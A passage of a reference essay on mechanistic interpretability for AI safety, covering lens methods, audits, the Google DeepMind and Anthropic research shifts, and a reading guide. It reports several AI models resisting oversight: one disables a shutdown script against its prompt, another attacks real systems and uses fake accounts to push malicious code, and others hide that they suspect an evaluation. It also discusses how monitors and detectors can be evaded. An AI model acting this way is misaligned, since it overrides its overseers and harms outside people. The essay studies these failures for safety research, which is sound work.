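Later work suggests that the early layers do contain readable concepts. *R-Lens* (2026) keeps the same average but calculates the derivatives differently, with rules similar to Golden's. It treats the normalisation denominators and the nonlinear factor of each activation function as constants, so for Swish at x = 2 it would use a derivative of 0.88 instead of 1.09. It also splits the gradient evenly where an MLP layer multiplies two signals, but does not change the derivatives through attention.

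In a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 on the name "Jordan", while the J-lens did not show it until layer 20. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens vector for an intermediate concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens vector did. Most of the concepts that the R-lens found early appeared in the J-lens at later layers, so its main benefit is showing more accurately where a concept first appears.

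Another problem with the average is that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with their J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious words. In tests they describe as preliminary, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

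Computing a separate Jacobian for each cluster of contexts could in principle reduce the error from averaging. If one cluster contained the XOR contexts with a derivative of +1 and another those with −1, each Jacobian would be correct for its cluster. But the J++ lens then combines the Jacobians into one matrix per layer. Equal weights would give an average of 0 again, and discarding one cluster would leave a matrix with the wrong sign for every context in the discarded cluster.

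## What safety work asks of local and global explanations

How much safety researchers have to understand about a network depends on the question they are asking. The J-lens readout that contained "fake" and "fictional" helped explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in one test. A company deciding whether to release the model needs to know more broadly how it will behave when it takes a situation to be real.

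| Safety question | Inputs it concerns | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model do this? | One transcript | The causes that mattered in that transcript |
| Is the model in a known internal state right now, such as suspecting a test? | Whatever the model meets in use | A detector that works across contexts |
| Is a harmful tendency absent? | All inputs | An account of everything in the network that could produce it |

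A local explanation is enough to show why a model did something once, and it can do so even if it is wrong about other prompts. Investigators usually also want to prevent the behavior from happening again, so they need an explanation that holds in similar situations.

A detector's output has to mean the same thing in every context, so anyone who relies on one is making a global claim, but only about a single quantity. They don't need to know how the network computes that quantity or what else the network does.

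It is much harder to show that a model lacks a harmful tendency than to show that it has one, and no collection of explained prompts can do it. If researchers examine 3,000 prompts picked at random from normal use and find no sign of the tendency, they can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. A model that answers ten million prompts a day could still show it up to 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, an assumption that fails if the tendency depends on a rare trigger.

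Explaining a model's behaviour on a few prompts can still seriously weaken a claim that the model lacks a harmful tendency. If the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, a thousand more successes in similar tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

### Explaining what a model did

Some local questions can be answered without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the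 model always complied. This is good evidence that the conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in that setup.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a test of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports no real-world harm.

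The setup may have contributed, since some of the instructions mistakenly barred access to the network needed for the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions. But the unrelated project was never part of the exercise, and the model hadn't properly checked whether that project was connected to the target.

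*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed this and other incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These are high-level descriptions of behaviour that several mechanisms could produce. For example, a model that wrongly treats a project as part of a test may never have represented the possibility that it was real, or may have represented it and carried on. The transcript could look the same in both cases, but the remedies would probably differ.

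A local look at the internals could help here. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decisions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has put significant effort into these investigations, including this one. But an investigator who already has a story about the incident may find activations to fit it. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability finding against explicit alternative explanations and stating the uncertainty, which seems especially important when there is only one transcript to explain.

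Both organisations also compared Mythos 5 with newer models, which misbehaved far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Counting bad actions can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would produce good behaviour in a test.

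### Audits before release

Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity when it audited Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As Nanda and colleagues recount, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being evaluated, and when they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

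The experiment showed that a score of zero was not evidence of a well-aligned model. The 8% is harder to interpret. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. The subtraction might also have disturbed something else that affects behaviour. The figure covers only the situations in those tests, which may be quite unlike those in actual use.

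Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 had a new tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together, using reinforcement learning to reward accurate reconstruction. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The method resembles an SAE, with text in place of the list of active features.

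The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, such as different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

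The checks are necessary because training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. A fluent guess might help while getting some details wrong. A critical post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts an investigator is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Corroborating a case addresses the first objection for that case, but doesn't show how many similar cases the tool missed. The audit could therefore establish that Opus 4.6 sometimes hid its suspicion, but not that it had no other hidden beliefs.

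### Arguing that a tendency is absent

Developers still have to make some judgement about inputs that nobody has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes known misalignment from unknown misalignment, which could be pervasive or appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. All of this evidence is indirect, and none of it is a global explanation of the network.

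Context-dependent misalignment is closer to the rare-trigger problem. For this kind, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low, relying partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit it. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

An outside review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". All three work at METR, which evaluates AI models. Their review was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted parts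 of it, but did neither.

Searching records of past behaviour has the same limit, however large the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two scans of transcripts, run after Claude models broke into outside systems in several other tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that turned out to matter. The second covered roughly 481 million, from which a simple filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is strong evidence about what the models did in those transcripts, but it can't show what they would do in a situation that none of the transcripts contains.

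### Detecting a known state

Monitoring requires less understanding of the model than a root-cause investigation or a proof of absence. A linear probe that detects an internal state may be enough, even if nobody knows where the state came from or which circuits use it. The probe does need to work on kinds of text that were missing from its training data.

Rare states are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose one response in 100,000 involves the state, and a detector catches 90% of those responses but also flags 0.1% of the others. In a million responses, it will catch about 9 of the 10 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Such a detector would be a poor basis for automatically blocking the model, but it is useful for choosing which transcripts to examine, and a local explanation could then help to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

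SAEs and natural language autoencoders can suggest states that nobody thought to label, but each suggestion still has to pass the same tests on new text before anyone relies on it.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda and colleagues call the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a safety problem, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

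They give two main groups of reasons. First, rapid progress in AI has created new problems that researchers can study directly, including safety concerns that were once hypothetical. Second, they judged in retrospect that the useful results of interpretability had come from very incomplete understanding of models, and that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach.

Their experience with SAEs influenced them strongly. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given sparsity, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful for a particular purpose. They learned more from the disappointing results on practical tasks. Even in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAEs did not beat simple steering, although a major hope for SAEs had been that they would find cleaner directions.

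A practical task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because the first group knew the goal, the exercise could test whether the second had understood something important about the model. But success on a task can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on models that openly write "I should lie now" but fail on real deception.

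*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods are resource-intensive, and if they have to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals, only the research that wins on the chosen measure will survive. The shutdown experiment shows why someone might worry. The researchers stopped once a change to the prompt had worked, so they learned why Gemini resisted but not how it weighs one instruction against another. Stopping there was sensible, because the answer they had was enough for their purpose.

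A commenter on the announcement objected that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, from their expected uses. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be right and report some disagreement within the team. They want part of the field to keep doing basic science, but think curiosity already attracts more researchers to it than its value justifies.

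### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs and the J-lens, described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

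Reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors need access to the activations. Interpretability is also needed because people have to investigate a growing number of incidents and explain them to the public. Lindsey also wants it to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

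Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued largely from what the ambitious programme had failed to deliver, whereas Lindsey, at Anthropic, stresses that safety work needs interpretability now. Anthropic has also continued some basic research, including attempts to describe a model's computation at levels above individual components.

The two announcements are not independent judgments. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's post, and the post's leading example was the audit of Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's team.

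### The case for full understanding

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". Leo Gao (2025) responded to this general pessimism in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that "the reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated" (AMI is ambitious mechanistic interpretability). Gao, who co-wrote the study of weight-sparse transformers, was expressing a personal view, not OpenAI's.

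Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives the programmer a little information, and the results together may be misleading. A proper debugger shows all at once which assumptions were wrong. A similarly full view of a model would matter most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts just like one that isn't.

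The other argument is that understanding why an alignment method works gives researchers a better chance of predicting when it will stop working on future models. Passing today's tests doesn't show when that will happen, and Gao expects many of the pragmatic methods to break eventually.

Gao also argues that ambitious research can get good feedback. One measure is EleutherAI's test, which runs the model on activations estimated from feature labels. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a neuron records only whether a bracket is open, its value from any other text with an open bracket should work equally well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far away the goal is.

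The plan is to understand a model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. Sparse training has already produced much smaller circuits than the one for IOI. But these circuits explain only some of a model's tasks, not the whole model, and Gao admits that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are not nearly as interpretable as those in the published circuits.

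One supporter who commented on the essay argued that if developers find an internal sign of bad behaviour and train the model until the sign disappears, they may teach it to hide the behaviour. Using the same sign to choose between models also creates pressure to hide the behaviour, but more slowly. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause and might be harder for a model to evade, but nobody yet understands models well enough to test that.

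Others are optimistic for different reasons. Cammarata was pessimistic for years but now thinks neurons are readable enough to make detailed understanding far more likely. Goodfire, a company founded to make frontier systems understandable, declares in *on optimism for interpretability* that this can be done. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to existing benefits, such as the discovery of induction heads leading to better designs for some language models. Those benefits came from understanding part of the network, so they support the pragmatic approach at least as well.

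### How complete an explanation would have to be

Sceptics doubt that a partial explanation of a network would cover the parts that matter for safety. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between researchers, one participant estimated that a model with 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a very simple baseline, would predict text only about as well as GPT-3.5. An explanation that accounted for 90% of that performance might therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable, and more dangerous, than its predecessors. The participant thought an explanation would need to account for around 99%.

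The more optimistic participant replied that a model may consist of a great many dull heuristics, and that explaining the few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails could be enough. Ablations also put a model into unfamiliar states, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. Even so, this participant was pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to prove that none is deceptive, and thought this would need something like 99.9%.

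Current results fall well short of what safety work needs. The optimist's best example of explaining a component on all text was one attention head in GPT-2 small, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. Its general job seems to be suppressing words the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one for only 30 to 40%. Even when researchers can list every connection, much work can remain, since Turner and colleagues' tiny model has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

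A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal, since models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold. Perhaps full understanding only means being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer, and such structure does exist, as with the backup heads in the IOI circuit. If a probable answer is acceptable, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one.

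I think that this last step goes too far.

A probable answer based on a tested mechanism can remain correct in situations where one based on past behaviour fails. This matters most for inputs unlike any that researchers have tried.

### Local explanations without a global one

Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers could cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own mechanistic explanation, and still have no explanation of the whole. In the one-neuron network that computes AND, the local explanations do combine into a global one, because the two linear rules and the boundary between them give the complete function.

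The same approach becomes unmanageable in larger networks. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear rule. With 300 neurons, there could be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Ordinary text may use only a small fraction of them, and one explanation may cover many, but someone would still have to find where each explanation stops applying.

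An incomplete set of local explanations could be valuable for safety if people could tell when a new input fell outside every explained region. They could then restrict the model or check its output more carefully. The detector for such inputs would have to work on all inputs, including deliberately strange ones. That is a global claim, but only about the detector, not the whole network.

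## What to read and how to keep up

Someone new to the field could read one survey and then the original papers on either local or global methods. Surveys go out of date quickly. Those from 2024 predate attribution graphs, and the newest covers methods only up to mid-2026, before the argument about neurons.

### Surveys and textbooks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account. The survey came out in November and is about 130 pages long before the references. It explains how transformers work, so you need linear algebra and some probability but no background in interpretability. Sections 4 to 7, on features, circuits and how to evaluate them, are the most relevant to local and global explanation. It covers LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients only briefly. Barez and colleagues also point out that many researchers assume understanding a model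 makes it safer, although this is largely untested.

A beginner who wants to run an experiment may find an older survey more useful. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is organised by research question instead of by technique. If you want to know what an attention head does, for example, you can look up a workflow, suitable techniques and a case study. The survey briefly introduces transformers but assumes some knowledge of machine learning. The main techniques it covers are interventions, SAEs and ways of turning activations into words, such as the logit lens. It predates attribution graphs and parameter decomposition.

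*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey for people who want to change a model. It separates methods for finding the source of a behaviour from methods for altering it, and gives a formula for each. It lists over 200 papers, tagged by method, and Zhang and colleagues have promised to keep it up to date. It is a good reference for notation but has less on the scope of explanations.

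The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* is now more useful for its concepts than for its list of methods. It compares several definitions of a feature and has a clear diagram showing why it matters whether you patch from the normal prompt into the contrasting one or the reverse. It assumes you know roughly how neural networks work.

To understand what an intervention can prove, read Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They describe most of the field with a single formula from causal mediation analysis, the indirect effect:

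IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the part under test, z₁ is its normal value, z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it, and m measures the output. The formula contains only one input, so the effect is local until someone averages it over other inputs. Forcing x₁ to 0 in the AND neuron changes the output at (1, 1) but not at (1, 0). Mueller and colleagues explain their causal terms and compare neurons, attention heads, whole layers and learned directions as choices of z. They also asked for standard evaluations, and several benchmarks have appeared since. One is MIB, which Barez and colleagues describe as a set of standard tasks for testing circuits and causal variables.

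*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is better read second, because it is organised around unsolved problems. The review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025, and its 29 authors come from many of the main research groups. They divide reverse engineering into splitting the network into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. They also say that networks do not naturally split into architectural components such as neurons, a claim that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues have since disputed.

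*First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tsugrii, 2026) is a free introduction in 15 chapters, starting with the transformer. It is self-published, so it's worth checking anything important against the original papers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is a textbook on deep learning theory with one chapter on mechanistic interpretability, for readers who want the surrounding mathematics.

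### Different words for scope

None of these works divides the subject quite as this reference does. Research papers don't agree on terms either. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses yet another pair.

| Source | Terms | What they separate |
|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Query-level and task-level | A circuit for one prompt from a circuit for a task |
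| *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* | Per-prompt and population-level | An attribution graph for one prompt from one circuit for a whole task |
| Sharkey and colleagues | A particular decision and a general class of problems | Local attribution from mechanistic interpretability |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | Local and global | Work on part of a model from work on the entire model |
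| Rai and colleagues | Universality | What is true of one model or task from what recurs in others |

Attribution graphs don't fit neatly into the division that Sharkey and colleagues make, because they are mechanistic but explain a particular decision. The 2024 safety review's use of "global" could mislead a reader who has just learned the term here. The review presents path patching as a step from local interventions to global understanding because the method follows information across layers, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found this way covers only one task.

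The terms in the table also don't cover "all inputs". According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. By that definition, no mechanistic explanation would be strictly global. That seems too strong, since a virtual weight doesn't depend on the examples. However, Turner and colleagues needed a body of text to find out which virtual weights mattered.

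### Two routes through the original papers

Both routes start with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) because nearly every later paper uses its description of the residual stream. The prerequisites for a 2026 Northeastern University course on finding concepts inside language models are linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and PyTorch. You need roughly the same background for the original papers, though you can follow most of them without programming.

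For local methods, a sensible order is:

1. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for explaining one prediction with a simple model fitted around it.
2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), for what scores on inputs cannot tell you.
3. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), for patching and for how to test a circuit. Its circuit is for a task, but later local work relies on similar experiments.
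4. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), for what attribution graphs have found.
5. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), for how to build one and where the method fails.
6. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), for the attention that the first graphs left out.
7. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), for what averaging over prompts can hide.

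For global methods:

1. *Zoom In* (2020), for how much evidence a claim about a single neuron takes.
2. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for why features might share neurons.
3. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), for connections that don't depend on the prompt.
4. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), for what happens when someone writes out all of those connections.
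5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for splitting up the weights themselves.
6. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), followed by Drori's replication, for training a model that is easier to read.
7. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), followed by *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, for the dispute about neurons.

The J-lens paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), doesn't fit neatly into either list because it uses an average over prompts to interpret the model on a single prompt. It is best read with Nanda's review.

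It also shows why surveys are not enough. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the J-space as the range of layers in which the J-lens works best, but the original paper defines it as a set of activations. Someone who had read only the survey would misunderstand every experiment that swaps or removes part of the J-space.

### Where new work appears and who has checked it

Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which has a one-line description of each item and an RSS feed. The site has long papers, shorter notes and informal "Circuits Updates", and these deserve different amounts of trust. In the October 2026 update, which introduced the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Even the long papers don't go through journal peer review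 by default, so an outside review like Nanda's is worth reading.

Most other papers appear first on arXiv, which screens submissions but does not send them to referees. Some later go through peer review at the main machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Reviewers there read papers critically but seldom repeat the experiments, and they have a lot to read. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the conference's programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports growing concern about the number of submissions that don't advance the field, a problem that AI writing tools have made worse.

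It is useful to check whether a paper appeared in the main conference or at a workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026), in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work at any stage, so acceptance there doesn't mean that a result is finished. Still, its 2025 NeurIPS edition judged submissions on reproducibility and would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations.

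LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, have no referees, but specialists often reply in public. Drori's replication drew useful objections there. Ideas can also move quickly from these sites into more formal research. The R-lens began as a LessWrong post, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey built it into the J++ lens.

Goodfire's research pages mix essays, replications and full papers, so it helps to know which kind you are reading. Goodfire's business depends on interpretability succeeding, which is a reason to look for outside checks, such as inneratom-ai's tests of the claims about neurons.

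Barez and colleagues print formally published references in orange and all others in green, so readers can quickly see from the bibliography what kind of source supports a claim. They warn that green references are not necessarily unreliable. Skipping them would be a mistake in this field, because much of the work on attribution graphs and virtual weights never appeared at a conference.

Publication doesn't settle disagreements either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and how it took a third study to examine both. The field has no standard system for auditing experiments that would routinely catch such conflicts. The 2026 paper calls for the community to develop guidelines through continuous, collaborative reviewing.

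### Tools for trying the methods

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start because it runs in a web browser. It also hosts recent work. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey put an interactive demonstration of their lens there, using the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and released the code separately. A good first exercise is to make an attribution graph for the prompt about the state containing Dallas, make another with a different city, and see which features appear in both. This takes a few minutes and shows how much of a local explanation depends on the prompt.

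If you know some Python, you can run *circuit-tracer* or work through the notebooks that Barez and colleagues released, which reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an anonymous online guide to the tools of 2026, recommends three other libraries. TransformerLens gives access to a model's activations, NNsight can run experiments on very large models using remote computers, and SAELens is for working with SAEs.

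Readers who prefer a course can look at Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a seminar that begins with mechanistic methods and then covers how people use explanations in practice.

### Questions to ask of a new paper

- Which inputs did the researchers test, and how did they choose them?
- How much of the model does the explanation cover, and what did they do with the rest?
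- What did they compare the result with?
- Did they intervene on the model itself or on a substitute for it?
- Would they get the same answer with a different random seed or a reworded prompt?

Barez and colleagues propose scores for many of these questions. Their scheme is the most detailed available, but it defines a behaviour by a set of prompts and measures most things on that set. A paper could score well on every measure with prompts from a single template, so the question about inputs has to come first.

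An average effect also doesn't show how many prompts are affected. Let s(x) be the change in the model's score on prompt x when researchers replace a component's activation. Barez and colleagues define coverage as the share of prompts on which the size of s(x) is at least a threshold τ. Suppose replacing one component's activation changes the score by 1 on every prompt, and replacing another's changes it by 10 on a tenth of the prompts and by 0 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, but with τ = 0.5 the first has 100% coverage and the second has 10%.

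It is harder to judge whether a component is specific to a behaviour. The proposed score divides the component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If removing a circuit lowers performance by 30 points on its own task and by 10 on each of two others, the score is 30/50 = 0.6. Adding five more control tasks with 10-point drops lowers the score to 0.3, although the circuit is the same. You can therefore compare these scores between papers only if they use the same controls.

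Barez and colleagues suggest using random directions, principal components, individual neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes as baselines. An ablation also needs a comparison with removing the same number of random components. A fair test of labels and diagrams is whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with them than with no explanation.

Barez and colleagues report that a small circuit rarely passes both of the usual causal tests, removing the circuit and running it alone. They also report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. A paper that reports a much higher figure may have found an unusually clean mechanism or may have chosen an easy measure, such as which of two names the model scores higher.

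The question about substitutes matters most when a paper claims that something is absent. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a set of transcoders, the original model could still have one that the transcoders failed to copy.
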